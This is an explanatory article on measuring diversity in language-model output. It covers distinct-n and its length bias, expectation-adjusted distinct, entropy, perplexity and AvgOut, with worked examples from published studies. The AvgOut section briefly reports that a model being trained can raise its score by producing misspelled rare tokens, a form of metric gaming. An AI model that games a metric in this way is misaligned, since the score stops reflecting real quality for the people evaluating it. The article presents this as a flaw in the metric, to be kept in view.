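# Measuring the diversity of generated text from model probabilities, compared with distinct-n, length and entropy

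## What is diversity in generated text, and where can it be measured?

In research on text generation, diversity means how much the text that a language model produces varies. A language model is a program that calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. A model whose stories all share a plot is of little use to a novelist, even if each story is fluent. Researchers want to measure diversity so that they can compare models or see the effect of a change in training. They have proposed many measures but have not agreed on one. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with these models for *Beyond One Output* and found no shared idea of what makes a collection of texts diverse.

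### The "I don't know" problem

Much of the work on measuring diversity goes back to the dialogue models of the mid-2010s. Engineers trained a neural network on millions of message-and-reply pairs, then searched for the most likely reply to a new message. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained one on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and asked it "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" The top-ranked reply to all three was "I don't know." Sensible answers ranked lower among the model's candidates. For the question about age, "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.79 and "Twenty-five" had −1.64 (nearer zero is more likely). In their film-dialogue test, four stock sentences of this kind made up 32% of replies.

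Searching for the single most likely reply tends to produce one that is passable everywhere, partly because of how probability is divided. "I don't know" appears in 0.45% of the training sentences, a high rate for a single phrase, and fits almost any question, while specific answers such as "twenty-five", "five" and "eight" split the probability among themselves. Li and colleagues tried an objective that also rewarded replies from which the original message could be guessed. To show that it helped, they divided the number of different words in all the replies by the total number of words. On Twitter conversations this ratio, distinct-1, rose from 0.023 to 0.051. Researchers still use distinct-1 and its equivalents for longer word sequences, known together as distinct-n, despite faults that later work has exposed.

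### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model calculates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities are the next-token distribution. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

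A language model that always picks the most probable next token gives the same response to a prompt every time. Sampling instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so one prompt can lead to many responses. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. The model first gives each token a raw score u, and the token's probability is exp(u/t) divided by the sum of exp(u/t) over the whole vocabulary, where t is the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, only two tokens are possible after "The sky is", "blue" with probability 0.9 and "clear" with probability 0.1. The probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25 at a temperature of 2, and about 0.99 and 0.01 at a temperature of 0.5.

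*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) shows that a language model's next-token probability is spread over hundreds of reasonable tokens in some contexts and sits almost entirely on one in others. The distribution also has a tail of tens of thousands of improbable tokens, which together come up often enough to derail a text. The paper proposes nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 0.9. Because this removes options, it matters whether researchers calculate a probability-based diversity score before or after trimming.

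During training, by contrast, the network reads a human-written text and predicts each token from the human tokens before it, whatever it predicted earlier. This is called teacher forcing. When the model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next. Bengio and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to bring training closer to generation by randomly choosing, at each training step, between the true token and the model's own. Because the contexts differ, next-token distributions collected along a human text differ from those collected along the model's own output, and a diversity score can depend on which distributions are used.

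### Within a response, across a response set, across a corpus

Researchers use the one word "diversity" for variety at three levels, and a model can do well at one while failing at another.

Variety within a single response is the opposite of repetition. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early large language model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and searched for a highly probable continuation. The result kept repeating the name of the same Mexican university until the text ended. They found that the probability of a phrase increases each time it is repeated.

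A response set is several responses to the same prompt, and its diversity is how much they differ. Ten responses can be identical even if none of them repeats itself. Diversity at this level matters to someone who wants a choice of story ideas, and it can't be judged from one response. Reif and colleagues give the example of a request for a short biography of an invented historical figure, where most of the characters in the sampled biographies were named "Elara".

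Corpus diversity is the diversity of the pooled responses to many different prompts. Li and colleagues measured diversity at this level, which suited their problem because a model that replies "I don't know" to two thousand messages produces a corpus with very few distinct words.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) precisely distinguished the last two levels in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and defined both levels using D, which can be any measure that gives a set of texts a score. Per-input diversity is the average of D over the 500 response sets. Cross-input diversity is D calculated on one set containing the first response to each prompt. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but very different answers to different prompts, has no per-input diversity and high cross-input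 diversity.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about training depending on the level at which they measured diversity. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a large collection of text. A post-trained model, which many papers call "aligned" or "instruction-tuned", has been trained further on instructions, human preferences or rewards. Kirk and colleagues found that training with a reward learned from human preferences, after training on example answers, cut per-input diversity substantially and cross-input diversity by less. *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka, 2026) reviews this and later studies, including one in which post-trained models used more varied vocabulary across prompts than their base models did. It concludes that the effect of post-training depends on the aspect of diversity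 and on the sampling method.

### Form, content and relevance

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers to write sets of replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" Another includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful." Both sets vary in wording (form diversity), but only the first varies in meaning (content diversity). People's ratings separated the two kinds of set, but distinct-n did not.

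Li and colleagues had already found that penalising overlap between candidate replies made the wording more varied but not the meaning, since the model could replace "I don't know" with "I haven't a clue". What counts as a difference in content also depends partly on purpose. Reif and colleagues interviewed a researcher who described stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether to call them similar.

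In post-trained models, diversity of wording can rise while diversity of content falls. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the Olmo 3 models through their training stages on 15 tasks, with 16 responses per prompt. It measured content diversity as the average distance between the sentence embeddings of the responses in a set. Sentence embeddings are lists of numbers that a separate network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two post-trained versions, while the paper's measure of wording diversity held steady or rose. On story prompts, wording diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in one of the post-trained versions, while the content distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The evidence for the fall in content diversity is stronger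 than the evidence for the rise in wording diversity, because the responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and low temperatures push models towards repetition. Loops inside the base model's stories may account for some of its low wording score.

Relevance, or how well a response fits its prompt, is also distinct from diversity. Holtzman and colleagues also continued the unicorn story by sampling from the full distribution, and got a passage about Bolivian cattle and a director who quotes the animals as saying "Lunch, marge." The passage is varied but barely relates to the story. People find it hard to judge the two qualities separately. In Tevet and Berant's pilot tests, raters gave low diversity scores to sets that were diverse but badly written, until the instructions explicitly told them to ignore quality.

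Relevance also limits how different good answers can be. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported that language models repeat themselves and one another even on open-ended requests. They counted responses as alike when the similarity of their embeddings passed a threshold such as 0.8, and they compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, whose typical similarity is about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to this baseline and instead used pairs of answers that gave the same prompt different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also passed 0.8, because they answered the same request in a similar style. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still passed two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained after the correction. A raw similarity score therefore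 needs a baseline from the same prompt before it can be read as a lack of diversity.

### Entropy, perplexity and correlation

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain a draw from a distribution is. It is defined as H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each option and the sum runs over all options. If the tokens "blue" and "clear" each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy with natural logarithms is 0.69. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.33, and if one token is certain, it is zero.

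Raising e to the power of the entropy makes these figures easier to read, because it gives an effective number of options: 2 for the even split, 1.38 for the lopsided one and 1 for certainty. At a temperature of 2, where the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, it is 1.75. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) explain in *LLM Probability Concentration* that a distribution with entropy H is as uncertain as a fair die with exp(H) faces. The same conversion works for whole responses, and *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) uses it to report an effective number of distinguishable outputs.

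The meaning of an entropy value depends on the distribution used to compute it. Next-token entropy describes the model's probabilities at one step, while count entropy describes how often words or word sequences occur in existing text. One can also sort responses by idea, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with 750 answers from 15 models asked for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Counting every metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 6.23, partly because some answers gave several. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, it was 1.86. The river accounted for 85.1% of these answers and rarer metaphors for the rest, so 1.86 does not mean that two metaphors were popular. An effective number is best read alongside the share of the most common option.

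Perplexity is related to entropy and often confused with it. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over an actual text. If the text continues with "blue", that token alone has a perplexity of 1.11; if it continues with "clear", the perplexity is 10. Entropy instead averages surprise over all the tokens that might come next, weighted by their probabilities. Low perplexity on human writing means that the model predicts such writing well, not that it produces varied text. Tevet and Berant point out that a model that gives every token the same probability is as diverse as a model can be, but has very high perplexity. Li and colleagues declined to use perplexity because they had designed their method to avoid the most likely replies.

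To test a diversity measure, researchers usually correlate its scores with people's ratings or with a setting they control. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, replaces the numbers with their ranks, so it measures only how well the two rankings agree. Tevet and Berant chose Spearman's because they wanted measures that rank texts correctly by diversity.

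### Three places to take the measurement

A diversity score can be computed from the sampled words, from the generating model's own probabilities, or from the probabilities that a separate scoring model assigns to the words.

Distinct-n, count entropy and distances between embeddings are computed from the sampled words. They need only the text, so they work equally well on a closed commercial system and on human writing. However, they don't capture what else the model might have produced. A sampled "blue" looks the same whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99. *AVGOUT* (Niu and Bansal, 2020) criticises token counting for this reason, since the output is only one sample from the model's distribution.

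Their own measure, AvgOut, averages the model's next-token distributions over many positions. They collected the distributions under teacher forcing, reasoning that a model fed its own dull choices would exaggerate its bias. Yang and colleagues also use the model's probabilities, but they follow the model's own sampled outputs. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average next-token entropy. Both choices suit their purpose, since AvgOut is meant to expose what a model has learned during training and the branching factor describes what happens during generation. Neither measures how varied a finished set of responses is. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* treats diversity in token predictions and diversity in generated output as separate quantities, and reports that training on examples and training on rewards affect them differently.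 AvgOut and the branching factor also need the full next-token distribution, which a company can withhold.

A scoring model avoids that obstacle because it can assign probabilities to any text, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) place several responses to a prompt one after another and measure how surprising each is to a base model that has already processed the earlier ones. The surprise falls as the model picks up a pattern the responses share, and stays high if they have little in common. This puts human and machine writing on one scale, but the score depends partly on the scoring model. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore define diversity as a property of the responses, the prompt and the scoring model together. In their tests on artificial response sets, two scoring models gave opposite rankings, by diversity, of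 a coherent set and a scrambled one.

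## Why do distinct-n and response length mislead?

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) divided by the total number of n-grams. "The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its distinct-1 is 0.8. Its four pairs of consecutive words all differ, so its distinct-2 is 1.

Published distinct-2 scores do not all use the same denominator. Li and colleagues divided the number of different pairs of adjacent words by the total number of words, while later definitions divide by the total number of pairs. A three-word reply contains only two pairs, so under the original definition a set of three-word replies can't score above 0.67, however varied the replies are. For twenty-word replies, the maximum is 0.95.

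### Corpus scores and response-set scores

Distinct-n scores for a whole corpus, such as Li and colleagues' pools of about 2,000 replies, are usually very small. Their baseline model had a distinct-1 of 0.0056 on film dialogue, so each distinct word appeared about 179 times on average.

Other researchers apply the same formula to a set of responses. *Condition-Transforming Variational AutoEncoder for Conversation Response Generation* (2019) reports distinct-1 and distinct-2 for the top five replies from each dialogue model, and the percentage of whole replies that are unique. The model it proposes scored lower on distinct-2 than two older models of the same family. The paper points out that those two also wrote the least fluent replies, which may have raised their scores.

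The two uses produce numbers on different scales because distinct-n depends heavily on how much text is pooled. If a model picked every word at random from the same 1,000 equally likely words, the expected distinct-1 would be 0.98 for five ten-word replies (50 words) and 0.05 for 2,000 such replies (20,000 words).

### Why the score falls as text gets longer

Each additional word adds one to the total, but it adds to the number of different words only if it has not appeared before. If a source draws words independently from V equally likely options, each draw misses a given word with probability (V−1)/V, so all C draws miss it with probability ((V−1)/V)^C. The expected number of different words is therefore V(1 − ((V−1)/V)^C).

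With V at 1,000, a text of 100 words contains about 95 different words, for a distinct-1 of 0.95. A text of 1,000 words contains about 632, for a score of 0.63. At 10,000 words, nearly the whole vocabulary has appeared, and the score is 0.10. All three texts come from the same source, but someone comparing the scores of the shortest and longest would conclude that one model was more than nine times as diverse as the other.

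Human writing also scores lower when it is longer. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) scores 500 news articles with a variant of distinct-n that adds up the ratios for runs of one to four words, so the maximum is 4. The full articles, 452 words long on average, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences, about 76 words, scored 3.04. The full articles scored lower because they were longer, not because the writing became less inventive.

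*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) traces the ratio to research on children with communication disorders, in a literature going back to 1944. Psycholinguists had already found that the more a child said, the lower the child scored.

In text generation the bias matters more, because engineers can change the length of responses without changing the model. Many programs that search for a likely response include a setting that rewards or discourages length. Li and colleagues' program added a bonus for each word to a candidate's score, and they tuned the size of that bonus together with the strength of their diversity objective. Their results list distinct-1 and distinct-2 for each system but no average lengths, so a reader can't separate the objective's effect on word choice from its effect on length. The sample replies show directly that the new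 objective reduced stock replies, but the exact size of the gain depends on how much the lengths changed.

### Dividing by the expected number of words

To correct this, Liu and colleagues divide the number of different tokens, N, by the number of different tokens expected in a text of that length, rather than by the total number of tokens, C. They call the result expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD.

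An exact expectation would require, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it appears nowhere in any of the responses. Those probabilities are hard to calculate and differ from one kind of text to another. Liu and colleagues therefore used an upper bound, the number of different tokens expected if every vocabulary item were equally likely. That is the formula from the 1,000-word example, so

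EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V−1)/V)^C]).

The substitution relies on an explicit hypothesis that the expected count for real text grows with length roughly in proportion to the count for equally likely tokens.

For example, Liu and colleagues scored ten dialogue systems on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations with 5,800 test examples. Replies from one system, AdaLab, averaged 11.30 tokens, or 65,540 in total. Their distinct-1 was 3.96%, or about 2,595 different tokens. With V set to 30,522, the vocabulary size of BERT, 65,540 tokens drawn uniformly at random would include about 26,957 different ones. Dividing 2,595 by 26,957 gives 9.63%, the EAD that Liu and colleagues report.

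The table shows this result and two others from the same test. CP and UL are training methods meant to make replies more varied. The last column gives the formula's result for the same counts with a larger vocabulary.

| System | Tokens per reply | Distinct-1 | EAD, V = 30,522 | EAD, V = 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP | 8.67 | 2.35% | 4.80% | 2.84% |
| UL | 9.93 | 2.35% | 5.23% | 2.92% |
| AdaLab | 11.30 | 3.96% | 9.63% | 5.06% |

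CP and UL tie on distinct-1, although UL's replies are longer. The same distinct-1 score is harder to reach in a longer reply, so EAD, which adjusts for length, ranks UL higher. Across the ten systems, EAD also matched human ratings somewhat better than distinct-1 did.

### Where the adjustment stops working

For a given vocabulary of size V, the ratio of EAD to distinct-1 depends only on C, the number of tokens in the pool. Two systems that produce the same number of tokens therefore rank the same way on both scores. EAD can change a ranking only when the token counts differ, and the size of its effect depends on how C compares with V.

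When C is much smaller than V, equally likely tokens would hardly ever repeat, so the expected number of different tokens is almost C, and EAD is almost the same as distinct-1. For example, ten 200-token answers contain 2,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the expected number of different tokens is about 1,984, so EAD is less than 1% higher than distinct-1. Doubling the length of every answer raises the correction only to about 1.6%, while distinct-1 for real text would fall by far more. EAD therefore corrects very little for length in response sets, where many researchers now measure diversity.

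The same thing happens with longer n-grams. Liu and colleagues derived EAD for single tokens, but later papers also report EAD-2 and EAD-3. One natural extension replaces V with V^n, the number of possible n-grams. BERT's vocabulary gives about 932 million possible pairs. The correction would be under 0.01% at AdaLab's 65,540 tokens, so EAD-2 would be nearly identical to distinct-2. Real writing uses only a small share of the possible pairs and repeats them often, but the formula treats all pairs as equally likely.

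When C is much larger than V, the denominator levels off at V and EAD approaches N/V, the share of the vocabulary that the text has used. Adding text can't lower this share, so EAD favors the longer of two very large pools.

Vocabulary size also affects the scores. In the table, moving from 30,522 to 128,000 cuts AdaLab's score almost in half and shrinks the gap between CP and UL, so scores computed with different vocabulary sizes are not comparable. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that the size makes little difference above about 30,000, but their advice to use a common figure such as BERT's is sound.

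The 1,000-word source is a hard test of the hypothesis behind EAD. If V is set to the true figure of 1,000, EAD is 1 at every length, as it should be. If V is set to 30,522, as it would be for an ordinary model that happened to use only 1,000 words, the expected score falls from 0.95 at a length of 100 words to 0.64 at 1,000 and 0.12 at 10,000, almost the same fall as for distinct-1.

Results on real text can be better than this. Liu and colleagues drew sets of 2,000 sentences of equal length from several collections of dialogue. For film subtitles and the discussion site Reddit, EAD stayed steady as the sentences got longer, while distinct-1 fell sharply. The formula does not guarantee this for other collections or pool sizes. On Twitter data, EAD also fell as messages got longer. Liu and colleagues think this is because the site's length limit pushes people to pack as much as possible into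 few words. They call it unfair to use EAD there to evaluate methods that write longer texts, and they recommend plotting EAD against length on the training data before relying on it.

### How often each word appears

Distinct-n also doesn't account for how often each word appears, and adjusting for length can't fix this. It depends only on which words appear and on the total number of words.

Suppose two systems each answer 100 messages, and every reply has three words. The first system uses ten different replies, ten times each. The second says "I don't know" 91 times and gives nine other replies once each. If the different replies have no words in common, each system uses 30 different words out of 300, for a distinct-1 of 0.10. Their EAD is also the same, so neither score shows that the second system gives one reply to almost every message, which is the problem distinct-n was supposed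 to detect.

Measures that use the frequencies separate the two systems easily. Count entropy, the entropy of the observed word frequencies, corresponds to an effective vocabulary of 30 words for the first system and about 5 for the second. Niu and Bansal added up the shares of the 32 most frequent items in a system's output and subtracted the sum from one, separately for whole sentences, single words, word pairs and word triples. With a cutoff of one item instead of 32, the two systems above would score 0.90 and 0.09 on whole sentences.

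Frequency shares also have the practical advantage that a common phrase's share settles at a fixed value as the pool grows, whereas the number of different words divided by the total keeps falling. Niu and Bansal acknowledge that 32 is arbitrary and that any number near it would work. Neither frequency counts nor distinct-n captures differences in meaning.

### Length as a measure of interest

Some dialogue researchers have used response length as a sign of diversity. Niu and Bansal give Baheti and colleagues (2018) as an example. The idea has some basis, since dull replies such as "I don't know" are typically short, and a reply that adds information usually needs more words.

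Niu and Bansal consider length and distinct-n only weakly related to diversity. In their example, length ranks "I am sure that I don't know about it" (nine words) above "Dad was mean" (three words), although only the second reply tells the listener something.

Distinct-1 ranks this pair correctly, but only by accident. The long reply repeats "I", so it has eight distinct words out of nine and scores 0.89. "Dad was mean" scores 1, as does any reply that never repeats a word, including "I don't know". Distinct-1 therefore measures almost nothing on a single short reply, and a dull reply lowers the score only when it recurs often in a larger pool.

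The two measures also err in opposite directions, so they are awkward to report together. Suppose an engineer raises the length bonus used in decoding, and the model writes more without becoming any more varied. Average length goes up and distinct-n goes down. A reader could conclude from the first that the model has become more interesting and from the second that it has become more repetitive, although only a decoding setting has changed.

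### Comparing texts of the same length

The most direct way to avoid the length bias is to compare texts of equal length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cuts every summary of a news article to the length of the shortest one, which changed the ranking of the six models it compares. One of its scores is based on how far a file-compression program can shrink the pooled text. By that score, StableLM, which wrote the longest summaries, looked the most repetitive at full length, but Llama-2 did after truncation.

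Truncation removes the end of long texts, where repetition may be at its worst. It also makes old scores obsolete when a new model writes shorter summaries, because the cut-off becomes shorter for every model and the older outputs may no longer be available to rescore. The paper's more modest advice is to report text length with every score.

Even without truncation, we can sometimes rule out length as the cause of a difference in scores if we know the lengths. In the same study, FlanT5 wrote shorter summaries than StableBeluga (64 words against 91) and still scored lower on n-gram diversity (2.94 against 3.03). Since the bias favors short text, length can't explain FlanT5's lower score. When the shorter text scores higher, as the first three sentences of the news articles did, length could explain the difference.

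Another option is to compute distinct-1 inside a fixed-size window, slide the window along the text and average the results. Linguists call this the moving-average type-token ratio. In the news study it changed much less than the raw ratios, from 0.86 for the first three sentences to 0.84 for the full articles. The drawback is that repetitions farther apart than the window size do not affect the score. It was also one of two scores in the study that showed no difference between human and machine summaries.

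*Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) develops a method that keeps the whole text and corrects for length afterwards. The goal was to train models to write more varied short stories, using pairs meant to mark the more diverse story as better. An earlier method, which picked the story with the higher entropy, systematically picked short ones. Its preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, whereas the difference before selection was less than one word. The bias therefore isn't confined to counting words, since this entropy score comes from running a model on the story. Training on such pairs may teach a model to write less.

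For their own pairs they required the two stories to be within five words of each other in length. To evaluate the trained models they built a lookup table, in three steps:

1. They collected 800,000 stories from two models and grouped them by word count.
2. Within each group they calculated a diversity score for every story and found the thresholds that divide the group into ten equal parts, or deciles.
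3. They gave each new story a number from 0 to 9 according to where its score fell among stories of the same length. If the table had no stories of exactly that length, the nearest length would stand in.

A 120-word story is therefore compared only with other 120-word stories. The final figure for a trained model is its average decile over 70 stories minus the same model's average before training. Zero means no change in diversity after accounting for length.

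This method needs no assumption about how likely each word is, which is the weak point of EAD. Comparing texts within each word count also corrects scores that tend to rise with length, such as the average distance between the embeddings of the words in a text, which Deshpande and colleagues used. The correction mattered for their own models, which wrote longer stories after training even though the training pairs were matched in length. Without it, a word-based diversity score would have been too low for those models.

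The drawback is that this method needs a suitable reference collection. Deshpande and colleagues' table covers five-sentence stories, each containing three required words, written by two models. Researchers would have to build another table for essays or chat replies. A decile is also only a rank, so it shows that a story is more varied than most stories of its length, but not by how much. And because the method scores one text at a time, it doesn't capture repetition between responses.

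### Distinct-n in papers from 2026

Researchers still report distinct-n, often without correcting for length. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems. To get more varied solutions, they added a term to the objective that pushes each version of the model away from the previous one. They measured variety with distinct-4, pooling the four-token sequences from all the generated solutions. With one training method, the extra term raised distinct-4 from 0.20 to 0.40 on competition problems and from 0.28 to 0.51 on school word problems. Some of the gain is probably real, because the entropy of the model's predictions also stayed higher during training. But the formula doesn't adjust for length, so if the extra term also made solutions shorter, part of the gain comes from that.

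Other papers report distinct-n and EAD together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) include both in an average of eleven diversity measures in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, a study of text that a base model and its post-trained version write jointly, taking turns within a sentence. They compute diversity over responses to a single prompt, and their pilot experiment used ten responses. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, EAD for a pool of that size is within a few percent of distinct-1 unless the responses are long, so the average counts nearly the same quantity twice. However, Wang and colleagues also give separate results for wording and for meaning.

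Adjusting for length can remove a difference in distinct-n. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding a change to a model's internal activations that makes it express values such as security or achievement. One uses responses that the model gave without instructions, and the other uses responses to prompts that named the value. The first method had the higher distinct-2, 0.362 against 0.342, and the paper concluded that it produces more diverse text. Both methods scored 0.298 on EAD-2, which the paper included because distinct-n is sensitive to length.

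Han and colleagues' EAD-2 values are lower than their distinct-2 values for every method they compare. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, EAD is never lower than the distinct score for the same pool, because a text of C tokens can't be expected to contain more than C different ones. Han and colleagues must therefore have used a different baseline from Liu and colleagues, or different pools of text for the two scores. Their description of EAD, as distinct-n normalized by a random baseline of matched length, doesn't make clear which. The first method still has a small lead on EAD-3, 0.552 against 0.547, and on the spread of the response embeddings. But its advantage in word pairs may come from response length or from a difference in how the two scores were computed.

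## How does AvgOut score a model's probabilities instead of its words?

Distinct-n and EAD measure words that a model has already produced. AvgOut, which Niu and Bansal proposed in 2020, instead uses the model's next-token distributions. Averaging these distributions over many positions and conversations shows which tokens the model favors. A batch of text or a single reply scores lower the more weight it puts on those tokens. Niu and Bansal designed the score for training dialogue models and tested it on technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system.

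### Why not count words or list dull phrases?

A word count can't distinguish a token that was only slightly more probable than the alternatives from one that was nearly certain. Probabilities are also more useful during training, because a small change to the network shifts them slightly, and a training program can calculate which changes would raise a score built on them. A word count changes only when the model outputs a different word.

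Another option is to list dull replies and train the model to avoid them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) listed eight, including "I have no idea". They rewarded their model for utterances that an ordinary dialogue model was unlikely to answer with anything on the list. Eight phrases could not cover every dull reply, but they argued that dull replies lie close together in the network's internal representation, so a model that avoids the listed ones should also avoid most of the others.

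Niu and Bansal objected that a list of dull tokens stays the same while the model changes, so once training removes one set, another may take its place. They did not test this directly, but Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, ran a similar test on the names in machine-written stories. They measured the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name, which averaged 7.3%. When they told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names, those names almost vanished and new favorites appeared, such as "Hemlock", which Google's Gemma gave to 44 characters.

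Even so, the ban cut the chance of a shared name to about 1.6%, removing more than three-quarters of the repetition. A method that kept a running count of names and penalized the frequent ones cut the chance to 0.4%. Most of that gain came from another step in the method, which asked the model for five alternative sets of names with a probability for each. This step cut repetition by 89% before Mozo Quesada and colleagues added any penalty, and the penalty brought the total reduction to 95%. Fixed lists do become outdated, as Niu and Bansal expected, but in this test updating the list mattered less than changing how the model produced its choices.

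A record of dull tokens could also come from counting how often each token appears in the training data. Niu and Bansal rejected this because such a count measures the corpus's bias, and they wanted to correct the bias the model had learned. The two biases can differ greatly. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, found that "i" opened 14% of the replies in their training data but 72% to 74% of their model's replies.

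Jiang, Ren and colleagues also compared the two kinds of count in training, where they reduced the influence of common tokens using frequencies from either the human replies or the model's own. With one weighting formula, the model's frequencies gave a higher distinct-1 on film subtitles (4.32% against 2.87%) and on Twitter (6.23% against 4.13%). With another, the human frequencies gave a higher score on subtitles (5.03% against 4.56%) and about the same score on Twitter. These scores aren't corrected for length, but they don't show a consistent advantage for counting the model's own words.

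### From next-token distributions to one score

Niu and Bansal calculate the score during training, one batch of conversations at a time:

1. The network reads the human replies in the batch and produces a next-token distribution at every position.
2. The program averages these distributions. The result, D', has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, and the entries add up to 1.
3. The program compares D' with D, a running average from earlier batches, and calculates the score 1 − D·D'. The dot product D·D' multiplies the two probabilities of each token and adds up the products.
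4. The program updates the running average: the new D is 0.01 × D' + 0.99 × D.

Averaging is necessary because a single next-token distribution depends mostly on its context. Any sensible model gives "blue" a high probability after "The sky is", so that probability reveals little about the model's general tendencies. If a token has a high average probability across thousands of unrelated positions, the model favors it generally.

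Because the weight in the last step is small, one unusual batch, such as one with many conversations about printers, moves D only 1% of the way toward that batch's average. D still follows the model over time, since half of its weight comes from the most recent 69 batches.

The dot product uses D as weights, so tokens that the model has favored in the past count for more. The weights are needed because the entries of D' always add up to 1, so their unweighted average would be 1 divided by the vocabulary size for every model.

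Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and D = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The table gives the score for five possible batches.

| Batch average D' | Description | D·D' | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | Always the most common token | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | Same as D | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | Flat | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | Split over the two rarest tokens | 0.10 | 0.90 |
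| (0, 0, 0, 1) | Always the same rare token | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The dot product is the probability that a token drawn from D and a token drawn from D' are the same. In the second row, where the distributions match, it is the probability that two draws from one distribution are the same. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) call this the collision probability and use it to measure diversity in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Its inverse is another effective number of options, here 1/0.42, or about 2.4.

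Their measure compares distributions for the same context or prompt, whereas AvgOut averages over contexts first. It also compares the model's collision probability with that of a target, such as a collection of human answers, so it can show that a model is too repetitive or too varied. Both errors occurred among four models that wrote programs for coding problems. Before fine-tuning, their programs were 0.74 to 1.64 times as similar to one another as human solutions were. AvgOut has no target, so any increase counts as an improvement. During training, the ordinary loss has to limit diversity, since it penalizes the model for giving low probability to the words people wrote.

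### Rare tokens score higher than an even spread

The last two rows of the table show a weakness of AvgOut. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all four tokens scores 0.75, while a model that produces only one rare token scores 0.90, even though entropy is highest for the even spread. AvgOut rewards moving probability from tokens with a high value in D to tokens with a low one. Moving 0.1 from the most common token to one of the two rarest raises the score by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.1), or 0.05, but moving it between the two rarest doesn't change the score.

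A misspelled word is rarer than the correct one, so a model can raise its score by making typing errors. Niu and Bansal saw this happen and called it unavoidable with data as noisy as the Ubuntu conversations. This was one reason they also had people rate the replies.

The running average limits this loophole, but slowly. Suppose the model in the example moves its probability to the two rarest tokens and keeps it there. As D shifts toward those tokens, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.70 after 69 batches and eventually to 0.50, below the flat distribution's constant 0.75. So a model can't keep a high score indefinitely by relying on a few formerly rare tokens. It can still spread a little probability over each of many misspellings, because none of them becomes common enough in D to lower the score much.

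Separate work on GPT-2 suggests that the damage from favoring rare words depends on how good the model is. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) found that a small set of learned numbers in the network's last layer raises the probability of common words. In the smallest GPT-2, reducing these numbers to 60% of their strength raised distinct-2 from 0.32 to 0.61 for text generated with nucleus sampling. But MAUVE, which measures how closely a body of generated text resembles human text and is best at 1, fell from 0.85 to 0.18.

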